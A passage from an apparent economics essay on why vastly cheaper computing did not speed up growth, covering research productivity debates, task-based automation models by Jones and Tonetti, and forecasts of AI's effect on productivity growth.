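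Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing accounts for 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. These figures are shares of statistical variation, and any two things that rise together over time will appear closely related. Algorithms and weather satellites also improved during these decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a chess test suggesting that a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed far more computing to beat him a few years later.

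Thompson and colleagues reply to such doubts by pointing out that engineers run experiments before they buy bigger machines. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. These experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not show how much of the historical improvement it caused.

The link between computing and performance weakens when Thompson and colleagues apply a stricter test, comparing changes in performance with changes in computing. The chess estimate falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing, which is too imprecise to rule out zero, and of the weather forecasts only the three-day ones still show a clear effect. The protein result depends on five data points, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers they reviewed reported how much computing the researchers had used. The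 oil result comes from one company because, of the four that Thompson and colleagues had planned to study, two had too little data and the records of a third looked unreliable.

### From results to economic value

Returns to computing that diminish in rating points or degrees do not have to diminish in dollars, because the units are arbitrary. Thompson and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more computing improves these measures by only 0.02 to 0.11 percent, compared with a 0.25 to 0.4 percent rise in GDP from 1 percent more physical capital. But the Elo scale has no natural zero, so percentage gains depend on where zero is set. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,242 gains 12 percent. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the predicted results of all games would be the same, but this improvement would count as 24 percent.

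Whether chess programs have shown steeply diminishing returns also depends on whether one measures their rating or their score ratio against a fixed opponent. Under the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points higher is expected to score 10^(*d*/400) points for every point the opponent scores. A gain of 242 rating points therefore multiplies a program's score ratio by about four. Each doubling of computing raises that ratio by 52 percent, however strong the program already is.

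Further improvements in a program can be worth more than earlier ones, or less. A drug designer may have little use for a predicted protein structure until it is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement, so the gains in accuracy that take a program past that level are worth more than earlier ones. In chess, the value of improvement seems to have leveled off before the ratings did, since the cost of the machines that ran the leading programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell.

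The financial value of computing is clearest in oil drilling. An onshore well costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million, and offshore wells cost far more, so a tenfold increase in computing, which raises the success rate by 43 points, would save at least $2 million per well. Each further tenfold increase would save the same amount until the success rate neared 100 percent, so the value is logarithmic here too. At a given level of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out, while growth in its computing added only about 10 points a year.

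For the economy as a whole, spending on computing is a better guide than any of these measures. Suppose the value of computing to firms is *b* × ln(*C*), where *C* is the amount they use and *b* is a constant. One more unit is then worth *b*/*C*, so firms pay *b*/*C* for each of *C* units, or *b* in total. That total stays the same however cheap computing gets, so its share of income falls as the economy grows. If returns had been logarithmic, IT equipment's share would have fallen from 4.3 percent in 2000 to about 2.5 percent by 2023, with output growing by 2.3 percent a year. It actually fell to 3.0 percent, so returns to equipment have been only a little better than logarithmic.

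On such a curve, each 40 percent increase in computing adds the same dollar amount to output, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing economy. Diminishing returns in use therefore explain why so much more computing produced only modest gains. Computing's small share of income already reflects these diminishing returns, so they are not an additional explanation. Firms can partly avoid them by finding new uses for computers, where the first units of computing are again worth a lot.

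### Research productivity

Economists describe progress in technology with a similar pair of quantities:

*growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort*

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, each contributes 0.02 percentage points. If it later takes 200 researchers to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved.

The formula uses a growth rate because many people can use an idea at once. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, a carmaker that builds a second factory needs more workers and machines, but it can reuse its designs and assembly line layout. A better design can therefore raise output by the same percentage in every factory. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, research productivity was constant, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. In the mid-1990s, Charles Jones pointed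 out that research effort had risen enormously while the growth rate had not.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether research productivity had fallen in particular fields. It measured research effort as the effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the pay of skilled workers. Its most famous result is that keeping up with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

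Transistor counts grew by a steady 35 percent a year in logarithms between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7 percent a year. At 2014's research productivity, a workforce the size of 1971's would have raised transistor counts by only about 2 percent a year, which doubles them every 36 years, about as slowly as American living standards. Moore's law kept its steady pace because research effort doubled about every ten years. Weather forecasters needed 51 percent more computing every year for the same small gain in accuracy, and they relied on chipmakers who needed about 7 percent more researchers every year to supply it.

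Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crops and medicine. According to Asterisk, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose sixfold to 24-fold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as years of life saved by lower death rates from particular diseases. Research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3.

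In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed. Together these imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity by the 2000s. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### How to count ideas and researchers

In the best-known critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) first object to how Bloom and colleagues measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, output in 2014 was more than a million times what it was in 1971, and research productivity rose 64,000-fold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life instead of percentages, because life expectancy has risen along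 a fairly straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to match past progress makes output look constant, so any rise in the number of researchers counts as a fall in their productivity.

An OECD example shows how much the choice of unit can affect measured research productivity. Between 1980 and 2008, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Research productivity was therefore steady in bushels but fell in percentage terms, because yield growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year. The unit matters less if research effort rose, as Bloom and colleagues found for particular crops. If adding the same number of bushels takes six times the research, research productivity has fallen sixfold in bushels and by more than that in percentage terms, because the same gain is a smaller fraction of a higher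 yield.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they measured progress in percentages because living standards have grown exponentially. They added that if progress in a field is linear despite rising effort, exponential growth there is even harder to sustain. Their choice fits the puzzle about computing, which concerns a percentage growth rate, but it does not justify the wider claim that good ideas are running out.

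Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions clearly affect TFP, as do workers and capital stuck in the wrong firms, so the 41-fold figure is unreliable as a measure of invention. But measurement error alone could account for the 41-fold figure only if true TFP growth in the 2000s was about 40 times the official rate.

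The number of researchers is uncertain as well. Only about 10 percent of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, so much of its R&D had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues made a similar correction, their estimate of the increase in researchers fell from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then eliminated the increase by also assuming that half of semiconductor research serves other purposes and that chipmakers lost their most talented people to software.

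Dividing R&D spending by pay should adjust for talent if less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows ability. In 1976, shortly before he co-founded Apple, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard, while men with a four-year degree earned $20,516 on average.

Neither side thinks research effort on chips stayed constant. Guzey and colleagues present their calculation to show how sensitive the result is, and they call a constant number of researchers implausible. Even the eightfold estimate means effort doubled about every 14 years, so Moore's law depended on exponentially rising effort under either count.

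Bloom accepts that progress slows within each field and that the issue is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Research on vacuum tubes, for example, would have run into diminishing returns, but then someone invented the transistor. Case studies of existing fields cannot show whether enough new ones appear, and the evidence for the whole economy depends on total factor productivity (TFP).

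### Newer estimates from patents and firms

Two recent studies use Census Bureau data on American firms to distinguish finding ideas from profiting from them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked 45 years of patents to the firms that filed them and found that average patents per unit of R&D had risen. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D rose by 50 percent after 1977, but the estimate is so noisy that it shows only that the ratio did not collapse.

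Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms with faster patent growth raised their labor productivity faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the productivity growth that firms achieved apart from their patents fell.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that R&D raised a firm's output by more than it used to, but that innovations became obsolete sooner as rivals overtook them. A firm can then earn a good return on research that mostly replaces a competitor's product, and the economy gains less than the firm does. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields run out of ideas, and give transistor counts as their example.

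Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can decide to patent more of what they invent. The breakthrough measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it depends on wording. Both studies cover only the period since the late 1970s, so they don't show what happened in the previous four decades.

If firms are as inventive as ever, something else must have weakened the link between invention and growth. Asterisk suggests that markets now do less to move customers and workers toward the best firms. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share. Nobody has established why, but market power, regulation and weaker financing of new firms are possible causes.

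This dispute matters less for the puzzle about computing than for science policy. Whether ideas became harder to find or harder to turn into output, a given amount of research effort now raises productivity by a smaller percentage. Growth in the number of researchers offset that decline, and this balance is central to economists' models of steady growth.

Computers probably raised research productivity as the formula measures it, because faster simulations and better design programs let the same researchers do more. But chip designers had some of the best computing tools of any researchers, and their measured productivity still fell by about 7 percent a year. It would presumably have fallen faster without those tools.

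Better tools may not be enough, partly because a growing body of knowledge takes longer to learn. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists this among the barriers to research, along with the division of science into separate specialties and slower, more cautious work in larger teams. Computers can shorten a calculation from a year to a second, but a new researcher still needs years of training to know which calculation to run, at least until machines can choose it as well.

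## Why growth held steady instead of falling

Each doubling of computing power adds less than the one before, and each advance in technology takes more researchers. These trends alone should have slowed growth, yet output per person still grows at about 2 percent a year. Computers may have helped prevent that slowdown.

By a rough growth-accounting estimate, American labor productivity would have grown by about 0.8 percent a year in 1974–90, instead of 1.43 percent, without the contribution that Oliner and Sichel attribute to IT. The true loss would have been smaller, because firms without computers would have spent the money on other equipment. Computers did not fully make up for whatever slowed productivity growth in those years, since productivity had grown more than twice as fast before 1973.

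### Steady growth with five times as many researchers

The idea that growth depends on offsetting forces is older than the debate about AI. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, asked how well someone in 1929 could have predicted American output per person in 1987. A constant growth rate fitted to 1880–1929 gives a prediction within about 5 percent of the actual figure. It is slightly too high because growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterward.

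Meanwhile, many things that economists expected to raise growth had increased. Americans spent more years in school, and rich countries traded more with each other. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Under Romer's model and others like it, growth should have risen about fivefold too. Japan's research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while its TFP growth drifted down.

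Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had a large, lasting effect on American growth, or the effects offset each other by a remarkable coincidence. But the data cannot rule out a sizable change. Growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1880–1929, but it varied so much from year to year that the true difference could be anywhere from −1.7 to +1.9 points. The speedup in computing should have added only about 0.3 points, far too little for this comparison to detect.

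Many changes raise output without permanently raising its growth rate. Jones estimated that when investment in a rich country rises permanently by one percentage point of GDP, growth picks up for six to eight years and then returns to its old rate, leaving output about 1 percent higher. Growth can stay above its underlying rate only if such changes keep happening.

To explain why growth had not followed the number of researchers, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model. In simple form, the new equation is

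*growth rate of technology = δ × researchers ÷ A^(1−φ)*

where *A* is the level of technology, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. Romer's model is the special case in which φ equals 1 and *A* drops out. When φ is smaller, a higher level of technology makes the next percentage gain harder, so constant growth requires more and more researchers. If φ is −2, for example, each doubling of technology multiplies the number of researchers needed by eight. In the long run, technology grows at the growth rate of researchers divided by 1 − φ. Because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, long-run growth in output per person depends on population growth.

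### A constant path that cannot last

Economists usually interpret steady growth as balanced growth, in which output grows at a constant rate, income shares stay constant, and both could continue forever. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, distinguishes this from a constant growth path, on which growth is just as steady but depends on something that must eventually stop rising. For example, a country that invests a larger share of its income every year could grow at a constant, unusually high rate for decades, but it cannot invest more than 100 percent of its income, so growth must eventually slow.

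Schooling and research had both been rising for decades. American adults averaged about 8.5 years of education in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Labor market studies suggest each year of schooling makes a worker about 7 percent more productive. In five leading economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom), the share of workers who did research more than quadrupled. Jones divided the growth of American output per hour in 1950–93 among its sources, assuming that American firms could use ideas from researchers in all five countries.

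| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 |
| More schooling | 0.63 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 |
| Growth of the workforce in the five countries | 0.32 |
| Fewer workers producing goods | −0.01 |
| Total | 2.00 |

About 80 percent of growth came from schooling and research intensity, which have upper limits. When Jones assumed that a quarter of growth came from causes outside the model, schooling and research intensity still accounted for at least 60 percent. Only the 0.32 percentage points of annual growth from a growing workforce could continue indefinitely, and at that rate output per hour would take more than two centuries to double.

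Those limits may be far away, especially for research. Less than 1 percent of workers did research in 1993, even in the United States. If that share kept growing at its postwar rate of 3.6 percent a year, it would reach a fifth of the workforce in about 90 years.

Jones counts only people as research effort, and the table has no line for computers. Any effect computers had is included in the other lines. For example, if computers made researchers more productive, Jones attributes the extra ideas to the growing number of researchers.

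### How automation and better machines can cancel out

Balanced growth also requires steady income shares. The share of American business income earned by capital of all kinds rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023. Because tasks are weak links, rapid improvement in machines should have reduced that share, as it reduced the share earned by computing equipment after 2000.

Task-based models explain the steady growth with a second force, automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that automation raises capital's share of income, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Liu also accounted for machines getting better, and found that the two forces could balance even when machines do only some of the tasks.

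Let *b* be the fraction of tasks that machines do, *M* the total amount of work that machines can do, and *H* the amount that people can do. Each of the machines' tasks gets *M/b* of their work, and each of the people's tasks gets *H/(1 − b)*. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, total output *Y* satisfies

*1/Y = b²/M + (1 − b)²/H*

Capital's share of income is the first term divided by the total. In the table, people can do 1 unit of work throughout.

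| | Machine capacity | Tasks done by machines | Capital's share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1/2 | 33% | 2.67 |
| Better machines only | 8 | 1/2 | 11% | 3.56 |
| More automation only | 2 | 2/3 | 67% | 3.00 |
| Both | 8 | 2/3 | 33% | 6.00 |

Better machines alone raise output by a third, and more automation alone raises it by an eighth. Together they raise it by 125 percent and leave capital's share of income unchanged. The combined gain is larger because each change eases the limit on the other. Without more automation, the tasks people do hold output back, so better machines add little. Automation also adds little on its own, because firms have to spread the same machines over more tasks.

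For any σ below 1, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is

*(b/(1 − b))^(1/σ) × (H/M)^((1−σ)/σ)*

The ratio stays constant if *b/(1 − b)* grows 1 − σ times as fast as *M/H*. In the table, *M* quadruples and *b/(1 − b)* doubles, which keeps the ratio constant when σ is 0.5.

The two forces are linked, because better machines make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. This link makes a rough balance more likely, but it doesn't ensure that the forces cancel exactly. The balance depends on how much worse machines are at each further task. Capital's share falls if the remaining tasks are much harder for machines and rises if they are only slightly harder.

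### Why switching a task adds nothing at first

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $20 to process a batch of forms, and a machine that could do the work costs $40 a batch. The machine gets cheaper each year, and the firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $20. At first the firm saves nothing, because both methods cost the same. If the machine's cost later falls to $10, the firm saves $10 a batch compared with paying the clerk.

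Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for the whole economy. When costs change smoothly, switching to the machine adds nothing to TFP growth, and all the gain comes from later improvements in the machine. A sudden invention is an exception. If the first usable machine cost $12 a batch, the firm would save $8 at once.

How much growth economists attribute to automation therefore depends on how long they keep counting after the switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this with the contribution of new firms. New firms add almost nothing to growth if economists treat Apple and Google as new only in their first year, but they account for nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

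### What automation added after 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast machines improved at the tasks they already did. The newest version of their paper, a preliminary draft dated March 29, 2026, covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, when TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. It splits that growth as follows:

*TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)*

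The two rates of improvement, for machines and for people, apply within tasks. Baseline growth is the growth the economy would have if machines improved no faster than people. It is people's own improvement plus anything that raises productivity in every task at once, such as moving workers and capital to better firms.

Nobody can observe the baseline directly, so Jones and Tonetti inferred an upper limit for it from labor productivity. Adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this measure because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. The increase is at least *x*/(1 − σ), where *x* is the automation rate, the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With *x* at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, automation adds at least 2.4 points a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent or less.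 Dividing the remaining 1.3 points of TFP growth by capital's average share of 35 percent implies that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, using unrounded figures.

The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. They also find a baseline near zero plausible because official TFP figures already remove the effect of extra schooling. They argue that a college graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices without a computer than one in 1950.

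Growth seems to have held steady because automation proceeded at a nearly steady rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over roughly 2 percent of people's remaining tasks every year since 1950, with the rate slowing slightly after 2000. When capital's share is constant, output per hour grows at the baseline rate plus *x*/(1 − σ), so a steady rate of automation produces steady growth however fast the machines themselves improve.

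Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth, about 1.0 of the 1.2 points, would have disappeared. As in the second row of the table above, better machines would have mattered less and less, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even without new tasks for them to do, though inventors would probably have worked on other things.

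The next table shows their results by sector. All figures except those in the last column are in percent or percentage points a year. The machines' lead and the growth lost are minimum estimates.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth | Automation rate | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
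| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and other publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8 percent a year, fast enough to double in about five and a half years. The industry also automated faster than any other in the table, yet freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced its growth by only a fifth. Its baseline could have been as high as 9.0 percent a year, compared with zero or less in software and motor vehicles. One possible reason is that a better chip design raises the value of everything the industry makes, whether people or machines do the work.

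The losses for single industries are smaller partly because those estimates start in 1987, which gives growth less time to fall behind. None of the estimates isolates the effect of computers on the firms that use them. "Machines" covers all capital, including tractors and welding robots, and only a small part of it is computing equipment.

### How sensitive the estimates are

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automation rate using OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model tool that searches the web and writes reports. They asked it to list the tasks that each industry had needed since 1950 and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, then averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks done by machines was 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

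Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic, and plan to repeat it many times to estimate its margin of error. No official statistics exist to check it against. A language model working from general histories may also produce a smoother record than the real one, which matters because the steadiness of automation explains the steady growth. The published instructions for the car industry also require the model to allow for the fraction of farms that had automated a task, presumably left over from the instructions for agriculture.

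The results for private business vary widely with the automation rate and with σ.

| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not reported |

If the language model overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, the lower limit on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines could still have improved much faster, but the data would no longer show it. A loss of 134 percent of TFP growth means that TFP would have fallen without new automation.

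The automation rate and σ enter the estimate of the baseline through the same term, *x*/(1 − σ), so an error in one can hide an error in the other. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), slides for a talk in January, uses a σ of 0.5, and halving the automation rate still leaves a lead of 1.2 points and a loss of 45 percent. In the same slides, raising σ to 0.75, which is closer to the direct evidence on computing equipment, lowers the baseline to −4.3 percent a year. That would mean people's skills or the economy's organization had deteriorated rapidly for seven decades. Either σ between tasks is well below 0.75 or the language model greatly overstated the automation rate.

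The main estimate fell because Jones and Tonetti chose a lower σ. With σ at 0.5, the January slides reported a lead of 6.2 points and a loss of 134 percent, and a draft later that month gave the lead as at least 5 points across industries. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a February talk also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The March draft still produces the 6.2 points and 134 percent when σ is 0.5.

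### Two readings of 150 years near 2 percent

Steady growth could be a lasting feature of modern economies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe relatively stable growth in output per person and a stable labor share as long-standing patterns in industrialized countries. U.S. growth fits this description, since output has kept returning to its old trend. The link between better machines and automation could explain part of the pattern, because it helps keep capital's share of income steady as machines improve.

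Growth has been less steady outside the United States. Among the 14 other rich countries in Jones's 1995 study, Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom grew noticeably faster after 1950 than in 1900–29. War damage explains much of the increase in every case except Australia, because rebuilding gives unusually high returns. In Japan, growth jumped after the war and then slowed for decades. Even American growth per person slowed, from 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 percent after 1970.

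Growth may instead have stayed near 2 percent because several separate forces happened to add up to about that much. This requires less luck than it seems to, because if schooling, research and automation each rise at a steady pace, their combined effect is steady too, and none has to speed up just as another slows. But we would still need to explain why each rose so steadily, and the data on schooling and research before 1950 are limited.

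The evidence favors this second reading. The largest sources of postwar growth that Jones identified were increases that cannot continue forever, so they cannot keep growth steady permanently. An earlier draft of the 2002 paper was titled *The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth*. Productivity growth is back at its long-run average, however, and the lasting slowdown Jones expected has not clearly arrived.

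In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth above 2 percent. If growth was steady because schooling, research and automation kept rising together, it could slow when one of them levels off, or speed up if automation accelerates.

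## The inference that AI will raise growth slowly

Many economists expect AI to raise growth gradually, and part of their reason is the history of computing. The argument has four steps.

1. Computing became vastly cheaper, and growth did not speed up.
2. Growth did not speed up because production also needed tasks that computers could not do.
3. AI will leave some of those tasks to people for decades.
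4. Growth will therefore rise slowly.

Step 1 is true of the long-run average, but it is weak evidence about AI. Computer hardware's share of income was too small for its speedup to stand out in the growth figures. AI could affect growth much more, because it can do work that now earns people a large part of national income.

Step 2 fits the falling income share of computing equipment, though it fits software less well. The same step also supports the opposite forecast. If tasks that only people could do limited computers' effect on growth, a technology that can do those tasks would remove that limit. Most of the argument therefore depends on step 3.

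Jones gives two examples that support step 3. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training as radiologists. Today there are more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. More than 20 years after driverless cars finished a 2005 race sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, people still do most of the driving. But both examples involve software built for a single job, and today's AI systems are much more general.

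### Multiplying a share by a saving

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

*gain in TFP = share of GDP that AI affects × average cost saving in the affected tasks*

If tasks that make up 10 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 2 percent.

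To calculate the share, Acemoglu started with the tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, which made up about 19.9 percent of work, weighted by its value. Firms would find AI worth its cost for 23 percent of that work within ten years, which left 4.6 percent of GDP. Experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs by 27 percent, and labor made up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost of those tasks fell by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments had covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

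Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 with a central estimate of 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over a decade. They kept Acemoglu's method but, according to Jones and Tonetti, questioned some of the empirical choices. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with Acemoglu's figure at the bottom of the range. To produce a 7 percent gain, AI would have to affect about half of GDP with Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, or a little under a quarter with a saving of 30 percent.

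Some forecasts don't estimate the saving at all. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7 percent of the labor market. It infers that annual productivity growth would be about 1.2 percentage points higher if this happened over a decade. That calculation treats the machines as free and assumes that every displaced worker becomes just as productive elsewhere.

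| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's result, at Acemoglu's saving | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share affected | 4.6% of GDP | about 49% of GDP (implied) | 11.7% of labor |
| Cost saving in affected work | 14.4% | 14.4% | 100% of labor cost |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 7% | about 12% |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Progress since 2024 has made three of Acemoglu's inputs out of date. The 19.9 percent figure came from a 2023 assessment of what AI could do. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which few people in 2023 thought AI could do alone.

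The 23 percent came from a study of what computer vision systems cost, and costs have since fallen steeply. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis found that the price of "intelligence" that firms buy from AI models had fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract of their article reprinted in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor 2026).

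The 27 percent figure came from experiments in which people worked with early chatbots. When AI does a whole task, the firm saves the full labor cost minus the cost of running and checking the AI.

The formula's result depends heavily on its inputs. If AI became worth using for all cognitive work, which is about a third of GDP, and halved the cost of that work, the gain would be about 17 percent over ten years, or 1.6 points a year. That is more than 20 times Acemoglu's estimate, though the formula is only a rough guide for a change that large.

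The evidence that firms adopt new technology slowly still holds. Even when AI can do a task cheaply, it doesn't raise output until firms use it for that task. In a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey that ITIF cites, people who used generative AI reported saving 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. If every worker saved that much time and used it as productively as the rest of their week, output per hour would get a one-time increase of about 6 percent.

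### A model in which automation speeds itself up

Multiplying a share by a saving treats AI's abilities as fixed. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti instead model how automation could speed up. The economy in their model spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. These ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel, and in their model weak links slow it down.

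They set the model's parameters to match American data since 1950 and ran it forward from 2020 at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate machines have in private business. In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as in the computer industry. In both versions, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgment.

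The historical data cannot show how well machines will eventually do the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti ran each version three ways. In one, machines eventually take over every task. In another, people always keep 3 percent of tasks. In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

### When growth explodes

In the baseline, a single number, Φ, determines whether growth eventually explodes:

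*Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (p + m × s/(1 − s))*

The first part describes research. λ is the percentage increase in the flow of new ideas when research spending rises by 1 percent, and φ comes from Jones's 1995 model, where a lower value means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so 1 percent more research spending eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas. The second part describes production. A 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes people *p* percent more productive at their tasks and machines *m* percent more productive at theirs. *s* is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent, and *s*/(1 − *s*) also allows for the extra equipment that higher output pays for.

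In the slow version *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 4.13, so

*Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95*

In the fast version *m* is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

Φ is the percentage by which output eventually rises because of the ideas funded by an earlier 1 percent rise in output. When Φ is 0.95, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and the effect gradually dies out. When Φ is 2.06, each round is about twice as large as the last, and growth explodes.

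When Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With 1 percent population growth and a Φ of 0.95, that is 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate. With a Φ of 0.8, it would be 4 percent.

The value in the slow version is close enough to 1 that modest changes in its inputs raise it above 1. The table shows how, using the formula above.

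| Assumptions | Φ |
|---|---|
| Slow version | 0.95 |
| Slow version, but capital's share of income settles at its 2023 level of 42 percent | 1.16 |
| Slow version, but φ is −1 | 1.43 |
| Fast version | 2.06 |

The estimates of past automation matter as much. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses the automation rate *x* directly:

*Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output*

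With *x* at 1.7 percent a year, σ at 0.3 and total output growing by 3 percent, Φ is about 1. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be 1.3. If the language model that supplied the automation rate overstated it by a factor of two, Φ would be about 0.6, and long-run growth would be around 1.3 percent a year.

But knowing whether Φ is above or below 1 doesn't help much in predicting growth over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version had a Φ above 1, and output in 2060 was still only 19 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. Φ mainly determines long-run growth, while how soon growth picks up depends on how fast machines take over tasks.

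### The simulated futures

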